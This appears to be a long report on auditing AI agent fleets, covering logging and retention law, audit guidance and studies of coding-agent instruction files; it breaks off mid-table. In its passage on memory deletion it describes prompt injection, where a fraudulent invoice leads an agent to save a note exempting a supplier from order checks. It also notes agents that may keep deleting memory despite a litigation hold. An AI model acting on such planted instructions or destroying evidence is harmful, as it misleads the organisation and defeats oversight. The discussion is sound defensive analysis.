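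A log that sits unused in an AI tool is therefore probably not a federal record in the US, but a British authority that holds a similar log may have to search it and release parts of it. The authority could have to release even an incorrect memory note, with a comment about its accuracy. The ICO, like NARA, describes staff using a tool, although its reasoning about stored information seems to extend to notes that agents write. The right covers only information the authority holds, so a request won't recover traces that the authority's software has already deleted.

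### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act borrows its approach from product safety, so it regulates a system's ability to log as well as how long organizations keep the logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and should support monitoring by both the company that supplies the system and the organization that uses it.

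The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the logs must be appropriate to its purpose.

Suppliers, which the act calls providers, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

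None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

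A fleet that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk. For fleets that do count, the six-month minimum is much longer than the 30 days for which some agent software keeps traces by default, but it will often be too short to find out how a practice began. If an agent's note from January shapes the screening of applicants in September, a company that keeps logs only for the minimum period will no longer have the log of the session that produced the note. The minimum also covers only logs that the system generates automatically, which would not normally include an engineer's reason for changing a prompt.

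The rule on substantial modifications could matter more for practices that build up over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, part of an annotated edition of the act, includes the definition of a substantial modification, which is a change made after the system reaches the market that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Suppose agents that screen applicants gradually save notes that favor certain universities. If those notes affect the system's compliance, they arguably modified it, even though no engineer changed the code. Logs that left out changes to memory would then miss the kind of event they are supposed to reveal. The definition does not mention memory, and the argument would be weaker if the provider had planned for agents to learn in this way.

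*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who is responsible for what, or to human oversight that does not work. An ordinary log might show that a manager clicked "approve" on a €20,000 payment, but not whether the manager knew that the agent had failed to find an order number. No court has settled whether this reading of the law is correct.

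### What auditors and standards bodies ask for

Internal auditors check an organization's controls on behalf of its board, often before a regulator does. Their professional bodies have published a fair amount on AI and are now starting to cover agents. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has an AI Auditing Framework for AI in general, and The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* adds questionnaires for boards, audit committees and risk managers. The IIA's *Agentic AI* (2026), a June 2026 webinar, encouraged auditors to start thinking about agents even if that year's audit plan didn't include them.

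ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information technology, released the fifth edition of its IT Audit Framework in February 2026, with new guidance on auditing AI and machine learning. Three months later, ISACA (2026) was advertising a session about autonomous transactions and six areas of risk that current audit frameworks miss. In *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, an article in ISACA's journal, Kale (2026) observed that organizations with agents probably already have some controls, such as human approval for high-impact actions, activity logs and limits on access. Those controls help an auditor establish what an agent was allowed to do and what it did, but they provide little evidence of how the agent came to do it that way.

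NIST, the US standards agency, asked for public comments on securing AI agents. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of the responses, the most common recommendation was to give agents few permissions, isolate them and control them while they run. Partnership on AI, the software company Splunk and the research center CSET all considered standards for logging and observability underdeveloped. An auditor who wants to fail a company for poor agent logs may thus have no settled standard to cite. (The technical formats are a separate subject.)

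Singapore has produced the most detailed guidance specific to agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is a set of recommended practices that the authority last updated in June. It advises organizations to:

- choose what to log according to their purpose, with priority for risky actions such as financial transactions and database updates
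- monitor exchanges with users, calls to tools and the model's reasoning separately, so that staff can locate the source of a failure
- make sure that nobody can delete the traces of problems and failures
- audit the system at regular intervals
- define which changes require a review, and review riskier changes more thoroughly.

The advice on deletion is hard to follow because an organization often learns only weeks later that a run failed, so it has to keep all the relevant traces until it knows which ones matter. In the invoice fleet, payments with a small overcharge would have looked like successes on the day they were made.

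IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements and a full one for changes such as a new model. It also warns that small modifications can have large effects, and it reserves its strictest review for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Adding one zero to the approval limit in the invoice prompt would exempt every bill between €5,000 and €50,000 from human approval, so a company would have to classify each edit by its consequences, however short the edit. Agents also write entries in their own memory, which nobody submits for review. IMDA's examples of review triggers include updates to models and tools, but not new memories. Limiting agents' access to shared memory, as IMDA advises, would reduce how far a bad entry can spread.

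In a case study it supplied for the Singapore framework, Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, describes using an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets the agent's limits, including which employee records it can use and how much money it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks any that exceed them. A tamper-proof ledger records each step, including blocked actions. Based on this description, an outsider could establish who authorized the run and whether the agent stayed within its limits. The ledger would not include the director's reasons for choosing a particular limit unless someone added them.

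Ant International, a payments company, has been trying out an agent builder that lets staff describe a task in ordinary language. The builder turns the description into a step-by-step procedure that compliance officers and other non-programmers can read and edit, and converts it into code only after a user confirms it. An auditor can therefore start from the approved procedure instead of inferring the intended steps from traces.

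Government bodies can also start using agents before their logging is ready. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gave its employees two coding agents in October 2025, after testing them and adding some controls. According to its case study, it began setting up central logging and monitoring during that first phase, to prepare for a wider rollout. Starting before central logging was in place was easier to defend because GovTech had limited the first phase to low-risk systems.

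IMDA also warns that employees may lose basic knowledge of their work as agents take it over, and may be unable to do critical tasks themselves if the agents fail. This loss of knowledge would also weaken audits, because a company without experienced accounts staff may have nobody who would notice that a 2 percent tolerance is unusual.

### Keeping evidence and deleting it

Security advice often conflicts with these record-keeping rules. *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, from the US research organization RAND, recommends that organizations disable, encrypt or purge an AI system's stored memory when they no longer need it. Stored memory can expose private data, allow a dangerous query to be reused or carry old tool results into a new session. RAND also links the advice to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that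 the model reads. Purging the memory removes any of these instructions that an agent has saved.

Deletion can also destroy the evidence of an attack. Suppose a fraudulent invoice causes an agent to save a note that a certain supplier's bills need no matching purchase order. If the company purges its memory store every night, the note can do harm for a day at most. But an investigator who later finds several odd payments from that day may be unable to tell which session saved the note or which agents read it.

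Of RAND's three options, only encrypting memory preserves evidence for an audit, and only for someone with the key. Disabling memory prevents the evidence from being created, and purging deletes it. RAND's stated aim is to keep AI systems from retrieving old memory, which a company could do by moving old notes to an encrypted archive that only auditors can open. Thieves might still obtain the key, and the archive would not satisfy a privacy law that requires the company to erase someone's data.

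Courts and regulators can override a company's preference to keep or delete records. *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Jones Walker, discusses a copyright case in which a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. It also notes that 12 financial firms agreed to penalties totaling $63.1 million in January 2025 because their staff had used unapproved channels for messages that the firms had to preserve. Those penalties did not involve AI, but Ramsden and Loring expect the same principle to apply, so that adopting a new tool does not excuse a firm from keeping required records. In the EU, the July regulation lets the European Commission's AI Office order the operators it supervises to retain any data and documents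 it needs to check their compliance.

Ramsden and Loring do not recommend keeping everything, which would create privacy and security risks and give opponents in a lawsuit more material to demand. They think deleting AI material may be proper if it follows a policy the organization can defend. The problem arises when an organization cannot tell whether it chose not to keep something, deleted it on schedule, left it with a vendor that will not hand it over, or lost it despite a duty to preserve it.

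They suggest that, for consequential decisions, organizations may need to reconstruct which system and version they used, what information it received or retrieved, what it produced, which controls applied, who reviewed the result and what happened next. A company could save those facts for every payment and delete the full trace sooner. It could keep prompts and the history of the memory store even longer, provided they contain little personal data. The Norvik note, for example, names only a company, whereas a full trace might include a sole trader's home address and bank details. However, an auditor can use such a summary to answer only the questions its designer foresaw. If it leaves out the difference between the order price and the invoice price, an auditor cannot use it to find the 2 percent habit.

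Ramsden and Loring also advise organizations to test whether they can preserve relevant AI material when a dispute begins. Lawyers normally send staff a litigation hold, a notice to stop deleting anything relevant. Agents do not receive that notice unless someone puts it in their instructions, and even then they may not follow it. A fleet with permission to edit its own memory could keep merging and deleting notes after every employee had stopped deleting material. To make the hold effective, an administrator has to either withdraw the agents' permission to delete or copy the memory store somewhere they cannot reach. The administrator also has to switch off the automatic deletion of traces.

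## Studies of instruction files in public software projects

Record-keeping rules seldom require an organization to explain the instructions it gives its agents, so it matters how much people explain voluntarily. Outsiders can rarely see a company's instruction files, but anyone can download those of public software projects, along with the code they describe and the history of both. Researchers have examined thousands of these public files.

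### What projects write, and who writes it

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) took a census of public GitHub repositories, the folders in which projects keep their code and its history. It covered the 22,854 repositories in 13 programming languages that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and some activity in the previous 90 days. On 16 October 2026, 26.3 percent of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, 59.6 percent did.

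Many projects have both files, and one often just points to the other, so Zarzycki treated the two as a single instruction set. The median set had 818 words. Zarzycki used Anthropic's Claude models to split the texts into 341,852 statements, each a single claim or instruction, and to label them by subject, force and other features. In an average project, 53 percent of the statements were rules, 30 percent were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and links.

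An earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects already known to use coding agents. In a hand-labeled sample, 75.9 percent of the files covered testing but only 14.8 percent covered security. Zarzycki applied the same topics to the census and estimated that 28 percent of files covered security. An auditor who searches such files for security limits will therefore often find none. The limits may be in the tool configuration, or nobody may have set any.

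A file's history shows who saved each change, but not always who wrote the text. Programmers save changes in batches called commits. Zarzycki counted a commit as AI-marked if its message or its author's address carried a coding agent's signature. Such commits created 17.7 percent of the instruction sets and made up 24.5 percent of the 106,279 commits that touched the files. The true shares are probably higher, because some tools add no signature and some projects forbid one. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5 percent prohibited crediting an AI, while 59 repositories required it. Two projects that use agents equally can therefore have very different histories, and even a signed commit doesn't show which lines the agent wrote.

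Some text comes from neither the project's staff nor their agents' work on the project. About 16 percent of the sets contained wording or headings typical of a coding agent's automatic first draft. In 93 sets, a development tool had inserted its own text. For example, the web framework Next.js adds a warning that its functions may differ from what the model learned in training. An engineer's name beside an instruction therefore doesn't prove to an auditor that the engineer chose it, or even read it.

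### Missing reasons

According to Zarzycki, 74.0 percent of directives (statements that require, forbid, advise or permit something) came with no reason. Most projects explained at least one directive, but only 10.8 percent of repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any of them. Such evidence would help an auditor check whether a reason was true at the time. The Norvik note, for example, gives a reason but does not name the invoice that failed to match, which an auditor could check.

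These figures depend on how the models read the text. Zarzycki, the only human reviewer, labeled 60 statements before seeing the models' answers. Excluding references, Zarzycki and the models agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82 to 83 percent of cases. They agreed on the broad subject area in only 43 to 50 percent and on the specific subject in 32 to 37 percent. The two stronger models agreed with each other much more closely, but models from one company may share misreadings. The census is therefore weak evidence of what the rules are about.

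This blind check did not cover whether a directive gives a reason, so human readers have not directly checked the 74.0 percent figure. But even if the models had missed a reason in a quarter of the directives they marked as unexplained, more than half of all directives would still lack one.

People do not always agree about topics either. Two members of Chatlatanagulchai's team labeled the same 332 files and agreed on 80.3 percent of the labels. They were assigning broad topics to whole files, not choosing a subject for one sentence, so their result doesn't show how well two people would have agreed on Zarzycki's statements.

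A reason that is missing from the file might still be in its version history. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, looked for such reasons in 83 projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor. The projects had 7,310 rules in 325 files, and the researchers found 1,540 meaningful changes to individual rules. For each change, they examined the rule, the commit message and the other files changed with it. They could establish a reason for only 511 changes, about a third. They accepted a reason only when the message or the other files clearly matched the change, so a patient investigator might find more reasons, with less certainty.

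Cai and colleagues also surveyed 99 developers, and 77.78 percent said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors. In the repositories, only 32 of the 511 explained changes, or 6.26 percent, were corrections. More than half of the 511 extended the rules to new parts of the project or supplied background knowledge. They suggest that developers remember frustrating errors better than routine additions.

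Other explanations are possible. The survey asked people to tick every reason that applied, so someone who had corrected one error and made 20 routine additions would still tick "correction". The respondents also came from a wider range of projects. The method may have missed many corrections, too. A rule about a new part of the program is often added with the new code, which shows what the rule is for, but a rule that follows an agent's mistake may be added by itself, with a message like "update rules". If so, instructions that respond to real failures are among the hardest to explain later, even though an auditor would most want to understand them.

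In 22 of the 32 corrections, the developer added a new rule instead of editing an old one, which is one way instruction files grow.

### Checking descriptions against the code

Some statements in an instruction file are easy to test. If the file places the database code in a certain folder, a program can check whether the folder exists. Ghimire and Damian did this for 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 projects, in four steps:

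1. A program extracted every mention of a folder or file in the project, which gave 41,090 path claims.
2. It looked for each path in the project as it stood in early 2026. It could not find 2,182 of them, or 5.3 percent.
3. Many of these were not errors. Some were examples, and others were folders that appear only when someone builds the software. Ghimire therefore reviewed a random sample of 180 missing paths and judged that 76 of them, or 42 percent, were real mistakes.
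4. Multiplying 5.3 percent by 0.42 gives an estimated error rate of about 2.2 percent.

They estimated a rate of 3.5 percent for the same projects' README files, which introduce a project to human readers, and they consider the two rates similar.

To see how the errors arose, the researchers replayed each file's history. Of 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, 1,151 went stale because the folder or file later disappeared. Maintainers apparently fix a stale claim at once or leave it alone. By the end of the study, people or their agents had corrected or removed 706 of the stale claims (61 percent), mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The remaining 445 had been wrong for a median of 59 days by then.

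The study followed each claim for a median of only 1.7 months. About one in 100 claims went stale each month. If that rate continued, a project with the median number of path claims, nine, would gain about one stale claim a year.

More than half of the real errors had been wrong from the start. Some described a planned layout that nobody built, and others named files that seem never to have existed. A company that checks its instructions only when something changes would miss errors like these.

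Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched instruction files only for names of functions, libraries, files and other parts of a program that were in the code when the project first saved its instruction file but had since disappeared. For example, the instruction file for Microsoft's pr-metrics project still mentioned tsyringe, a library no longer in its code.

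Of 356 repositories, 82 (23.0 percent) contained at least one stale reference. That percentage counts repositories instead of references, so it isn't directly comparable to an error rate of 2.2 percent. Of the 18,048 references checked, only 230 (1.27 percent) had gone stale. An average repository contained about 51 references, so it had many chances to include a stale one.

The 23.0 percent figure is also rough. One of the researchers checked 50 of the references flagged as stale, and only 32 actually were. But the method also missed any reference added after the first version of the file. Treude and Baltes present the number as a sign that existing tools can find stale references, not as a precise measure of how common they are.

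### Rules that the code already broke

A dependency rule forbids one part of a program from using another part or an outside library. Ghimire and Damian found 1,645 sentences that might contain such rules, and a language model picked out 357 that did. About half of these were too vague to test, for instance because they named a part of the program that matched no folder. The rest yielded 184 testable rules from 115 projects, and Ghimire checked the model's version of each rule against the original sentence.

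A program then compared each rule with the code's import statements, much as in a reflexion model, first at the commit that introduced the rule and again at the end of the study.

The program flagged 51 rules that the code already broke on the day someone wrote them. Human review confirmed 33 of these, or 18 percent of all the rules, and the code still broke nearly all of them at the end. In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed violations of 5 rules in a sample of 40 that seemed to hold. If it missed violations at the same rate among all 129 such rules, the code broke about 27 percent of the full set.

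One project written in the language Go had a rule that business code must not import `encoding/json`, Go's standard package for reading and writing JSON, a common data format. When someone wrote the rule, 107 imports broke it, and there were still 107 at the end of the study.

The team may have been moving to a different package and wanted only new code to comply. It may have hoped to replace the old imports and never started, or the rule's author may not have known about them. Ghimire and Damian think that many such rules describe the design a team wants, but the wording they quote doesn't show which explanation is correct here. An auditor who read only the instruction file would wrongly conclude that the business code avoids the package. Checking the code too would reveal 107 violations, but not whether any of them was a mistake. The steady total doesn't show that agents obeyed the rule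 either, since they may have had no reason to import the package.

Another project prohibited imports of MUI, a library of buttons, menus and other interface parts, and added that the team was "actively removing" it. Imports fell from 132 to 74 during the study. Readers could learn from this remark why old code broke the rule and what should happen next, so an auditor could check whether the team was removing MUI.

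The invoice fleet could easily acquire a rule of this kind. Suppose the agents have been paying Norvik Paper without order numbers for months, and a manager then adds a line to the prompt that forbids paying any invoice without an order number. If the manager does not mention Norvik, nobody can tell later whether the manager meant to end the exception or did not know about it.

Ghimire and Damian also asked whether agents break these rules more often than people do. They examined 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by a rule, of which 1,728 showed signs of an agent's help. Human reviewers confirmed new violations in only 14 commits, five of them agent-assisted (0.29 percent of such commits) and nine not (0.16 percent).

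The first rate is 1.8 times the second, but the difference comes from very few commits. Agent-assisted commits made up 23 percent of the total. If they were no more likely than others to break a rule, about three of the 14 violations would have come from them, but five did. When Ghimire and Damian compared commits within the same projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 10.2. The data therefore fit a somewhat lower risk, no difference, or a risk many times higher. Some of the other commits probably also involved agents that left no trace. Ghimire and Damian estimate that detecting a difference of the size they observed would take about 54,000 commits.

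### Contradictions and other flaws

The way an instruction file is written can also make it hard to audit. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists six "smells", the programmers' term for signs of possible trouble, drawn from 14 articles of advice on these files. The team looked for the smells in the files of 100 popular projects. They used a language model to search for four of them, with a researcher reviewing what it flagged, and simple counts for the other two.

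| Smell | Meaning | Files flagged | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats style rules that a checking program already enforces. | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | The file has 200 lines or more. | 42 | Simple count |
| Skill leakage | Every session loads instructions for a rare task. | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other. | 28 | 16 |
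| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since its first commit. | 24 | Simple count |
| Blind reference | The file points to another document without explaining its purpose. | 16 | 14 |

At least one smell appeared in 91 of the 100 files. The list of smells reflects what experienced programmers advise, and the study did not measure any harm, so the 91 projects did not necessarily have a serious problem.

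Contradictions are the most troublesome smell for an auditor. The file of a project called Inkline contained one instruction to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and another to put them in `packages/components`. An auditor could not learn the project's practice from that file and would have to check where agents actually put the components. The researchers confirmed 16 cases but probably missed others, since they reviewed only the files that the model had flagged. They also examined each file separately, and a company whose agents load several files at once could have further contradictions between those files.

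Lint leakage mostly wastes space, but it can also mislead an auditor, because the checking program may be the real reason the code follows the rule.

### Why studies differ on how often people edit the files

An auditor would want to know whether people maintain their instructions or write them once and forget them, but the studies seem to conflict on this.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Edited at least once |
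|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | Instruction sets in popular, active projects | 82% |
| dos Santos and colleagues | One file from each of 100 very popular projects | 76% |
| Ghimire and Damian | Files with path claims, from a broad range of projects | 62% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Files in projects known to use agents | 59–67%, depending on the tool |
| Cai and colleagues | Rule files in 83 mostly small projects | 36% |

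Part of the gap comes from whether files or projects were counted. A project with ten files counts as maintained even if only one of them has ever been edited. In Cai and colleagues' data, 36 percent of the files had changed, but 66 percent of the projects had at least one changed file. In the census, the share that had changed was 82 percent for instruction sets, 80 percent for AGENTS.md files and 68 percent for CLAUDE.md files. The last figure is probably lower because many CLAUDE.md files only point to AGENTS.md and rarely need an edit.

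Studies that follow files for different lengths of time could also report very different shares of edited files, even if the maintainers behaved in exactly the same way. Ghimire and Damian observed a typical file for only 67 days. Cai and colleagues stopped collecting changes in October 2025, when many of their projects were a few months old, and Zarzycki took the census a year later. If 30 percent of the still-unedited files received their first edit each month, people would have edited 51 percent of the files after two months and 88 percent after six.

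The studies also covered different projects. Almost all the projects in Cai and colleagues' study had one to three contributors, and 60 percent had fewer than 50 commits in total, so there was less reason to revise the rules. The census covered only popular projects with recent activity. It also left out files deleted before October 2026, and it treated a renamed file as new, which hid any earlier edits.

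Most edits seem to be about the instructions themselves. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues inspected 100 later commits by hand and found that 92 added, changed or removed an instruction, while the other eight made only changes such as reformatting. But someone who adds one line may not reread the rest of the file, so an auditor should ask when anyone last checked a particular instruction rather than rely on the date of the file's latest edit.

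### Private companies, other work and obedience

All of these projects are public, and private companies may record more or fewer of the reasons behind their instructions. A bank may require two people to approve every change to a prompt, which would leave more reasons on record. A small company may have no version control for its prompts. Volunteers on a public project have to explain things to strangers, so they may write down more than office colleagues who can ask each other. Studies of public repositories also leave out much of what a company's agents load, such as organization-wide instructions, personal files and memory stores.

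Software is also easier to check than most work. An accounts department can compare the Norvik note with recent invoices, but it cannot check an instruction to "query anything unusual" that way.

The finding that maintainers fixed 61 percent of stale claims may not carry over either. In a software project, the person or agent that moves a folder can correct the instruction file in the same commit. If Norvik starts printing order numbers on its invoices, nothing prompts anyone to update the note, because the change happened at another company. I expect stale instructions to last longer in this kind of work, but none of these studies measured that.

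The studies also provide little evidence on whether agents obey the files, because the researchers examined text and code and did not watch agents at work. Cai and colleagues came closest by having a language model judge, for 160 new or changed rules, whether the project's files complied in up to five commits before the change and five after it. Average compliance rose from 49 to 72 percent. But developers may have fixed the code themselves, since compliance was highest in the commit that changed the rule, when someone was evidently working on the matter. The study also had no comparison group of projects that left their rules unchanged.

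Only an ablation can separate these explanations. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation of 732 runs with three outdated instructions. Agents followed an outdated line when their task called for it, and they never corrected the file.

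## Why instructions stay after their reasons are lost

If agents follow outdated lines without correcting them, someone else has to delete those lines, and people seldom do. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that most changes to such files add text, although four in ten files had been modified only once. Chakrabarti argues that maintainers who no longer know why a line is there keep it because they cannot tell whether deleting it is safe. Chakrabarti supports this with a mathematical model, the histories of 247,694 instructions, and an experiment in which language models maintained prompts with and without written reasons.

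Keeping an unnecessary line does some harm. Models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows, according to research reviewed in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). A line can also become outdated but remain worded as an order. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a line telling agents to use `print()` for progress messages after the code has switched to something else. But this harm is small in each run and spread over many, whereas a wrong deletion may cause an obvious failure the next day, so a cautious maintainer leaves the line in.

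### Testing instructions by removing them

The median file in Chakrabarti's data had 39 instructions. Suppose nobody knows the reason for any of them. The obvious way to check is to remove each one in turn and see whether anything goes wrong, which takes 39 tests. The results can mislead when two instructions do the same job, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

Suppose the invoice prompt contains the lines "Match every invoice to a purchase order before paying" and "Never pay an invoice that has no order". An engineer tests the prompt on 100 old invoices, ten of which have no purchase order.

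| Lines in the prompt | Invoices paid without an order |
|---|---|
| Both | 0 |
| Only the first | 0 |
| Only the second | 0 |
| Neither | 10 |

Each line looks useless when the engineer removes it alone. If the engineer then deletes both, the fleet starts paying invoices that have no order. Testing every pair would reveal the problem, but 39 instructions form 741 pairs, and finding an overlap among three would mean testing 9,139 triples. Testing every combination would mean about 550 billion tests (2^39), which would take more than 17,000 years at one per second. If the engineer knows why a line is there, it may be enough to check once whether the original problem still occurs.

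The 550 billion is a worst case, and another method needs far fewer tests. The engineer can delete the first line, leave it out because the test passes, and then test the second line against the shortened prompt. Removing the second line now causes ten bad payments, so it stays. Going through the file once in this way takes 39 tests. If the tests are reliable and extra instructions never cause failures themselves, no single remaining line can then be removed without causing a failure. The result may not be the shortest possible prompt, but it causes no failures that the tests can detect.

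In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a related method, delta debugging, which tries to discard whole groups of clauses at once. They applied it to the short descriptions that agents use to decide whether to load a skill. They estimated that n clauses require on the order of n log n tests, or roughly 200 for 39 clauses. In their quick test, a model had to pick the right skill from six candidates. Because a cut could pass this test and still cause trouble in practice, they also tried the shortened descriptions in Claude Code and restored clauses where necessary. The descriptions shrank by 48 percent on average.

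Choosing tests that would reveal the damage is harder. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, so the company released the change on 16 April. While investigating user complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

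Good tests can sometimes replace a record of reasons. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company later removed over 80 percent of the same system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But some of the old rules were meant to prevent rare accidents, such as deleted files, and a coding evaluation may give such accidents few chances to happen.

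An accounts department would have to build its own tests. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent takes 300 clean runs per removal, so 39 removals would take 11,700 runs. That is feasible, but the runs would not test a rule for year-end credit notes unless the test invoices included some. A recorded reason is valuable partly because the engineer can use it to choose which cases to test.

### How forgetting makes a file grow

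Chakrabarti measures an instruction's age, a, in commits to the file since someone added it. The deletion hazard, h(a), is its chance of deletion at that age if it has survived so far. In the model, maintainers delete an instruction only if they can still recover its reason and the reason shows that the instruction is unnecessary:

h(a) = ρ(a) × s

Here ρ(*a*) is the chance that the reason for an instruction is still recoverable after *a* commits, and s is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. If the same proportion of the remaining reasons is lost at every commit, then ρ(*a*) = e^(−b*a*) (geometric forgetting). Fitting this curve to the histories of public projects gives s = 0.072 and b = 0.222. About 20 percent of the remaining reasons are lost at each commit, and half are lost after ln 2 / 0.222 = 3.1 commits.

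Under these figures, an instruction has a 5.8 percent chance of deletion at the first commit after its creation, 4.6 percent at the second and 3.7 percent at the third. The chances shrink so fast that they add up to only 0.29, however long the file exists. To find the share that survives forever, multiply the chances of surviving each commit:

(1 − 0.058) × (1 − 0.046) × (1 − 0.037) × … ≈ 0.745

Maintainers would therefore never individually delete about three-quarters of the instructions. If each commit added ten instructions, seven or eight would stay for good, and the file would grow at a roughly constant rate. If each instruction's chance of deletion instead stayed at 5.8 percent per commit, the file would level off at about 170 instructions, when deletions matched additions.

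A falling hazard alone doesn't guarantee endless growth. The hazard can also fall with age on a Weibull curve, another standard model of lifetimes, but so slowly that every instruction is eventually deleted. Chakrabarti compared five curves and found that the geometric curve accounted for 82 percent of the variation in deletion rates by age, compared with 29 percent for the Weibull.

The half-life of 3.1 commits is inferred from deletions, since nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered. The fit treats s as constant, so it attributes the whole decline to forgetting. The number also depends on the method. A straight-line fit to the combined data for the first 50 commits gives a decline of about 4 percent per commit, which would imply a half-life of about 16 commits.

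### What happened to 247,694 instructions

The field data come from 1,867 public repositories. Chakrabarti's program split each version of an instruction file into single commands and matched them with the commands in the next version, allowing for changes in wording. In a hand check of 50 version changes, all of the program's matches were correct, and it found 93 percent of the true matches.

On average, the number of instructions in a file peaked at 226 percent above the first version. The median file grew by only about 19 percent, so a minority of files account for much of the average increase. Of the repositories with several versions, 26.6 percent ended with fewer instructions than they started with.

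About half of the instructions, 125,270, had disappeared by the end of the data. Of these, 67.2 percent were removed in wholesale rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. The share rises to 76.8 percent if the threshold is lowered to half. Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers needing a reason to remove one instruction but not to remove them all. The commit messages rarely include a motive. Only 5 percent of the subject lines for rewrites described the file as too long or in need of trimming, and none described it as no longer working.

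Files began growing again after a rewrite, but the size of the rebound depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In 52 files with enough history, the mean number of instructions fell to 59.5 percent of its earlier level and recovered to 91.5 percent within ten commits, but the median file was still 61 percent smaller than before the rewrite. Some of the regrowth came from maintainers adding back instructions that the file had contained before, 60 percent of which a rewrite had removed. An auditor who finds a short file should look at the version before the last rewrite, because it may contain rules that the organization will soon need again.

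Chakrabarti tested forgetting against several other explanations for the pattern of deletions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions go out of date. | Maintainers delete old instructions more often than new ones. | The deletion hazard fell by about 3 percent with each commit. |
| Weak instructions go early and leave the sturdy ones. | The decline vanishes once the analysis allows for such differences. | Differences of this kind explained at most 31 percent of it. |
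| Maintainers have little time, and long files spread it thinly. | The decline vanishes once the analysis allows for file size. | The hazard still fell by about 6 percent with each commit. |
| Maintainers forget the reasons. | People delete their own instructions more often than other people's. | An instruction's author deleted it 1.33 times as often as others did. |

These results are strong evidence against the first explanation. They support forgetting less strongly, because people may feel freer to delete their own lines than a colleague's. The difference was also smaller, 1.16 times, when Chakrabarti compared neighboring instructions in the same section and commit. Trial and error could also produce the falling curve, if people add lines, remove the ones that don't help at the next commit and keep the rest. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could have some real teams record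 their reasons and others not, then compare what they delete. Chakrabarti ran a similar experiment with language models in place of teams.

### An experiment with a known answer

In a real project, nobody knows the shortest prompt that would work. Chakrabarti avoided this problem by inverting IFEval, a benchmark that gives a model a writing task with explicit requirements, such as "use no commas", and checks the response with a program.

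1. Hide the requirements. They become the reference prompt, with 2.2 instructions on average.
2. Keep the checking programs.
3. Have a stronger model write a vague description of the task, such as drafting a product announcement.
4. Let one model, the maintainer, try to rebuild the missing instructions by adding and deleting lines, while another, the executor, writes a response using the current prompt.

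In each round, the programs checked two of the hidden requirements. The results showed the maintainer that the response had, say, the wrong number of sentences, but not what the right number was. A fresh session served as maintainer every round and had access only to the current prompt, the latest results and any comments from earlier rounds. Both models were Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

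One group of maintainers wrote no comments. A second group saw generic comments with no useful content, to test whether the mere presence of comments made a difference. The third group recorded the failure that prompted each instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses had already failed. The software removed all comments before the executor saw the prompt. These are the results for 184 tasks after 51 rounds:

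| Comments | Final number of instructions | Excess over the reference | Requirements met at the start | Requirements met at the end |
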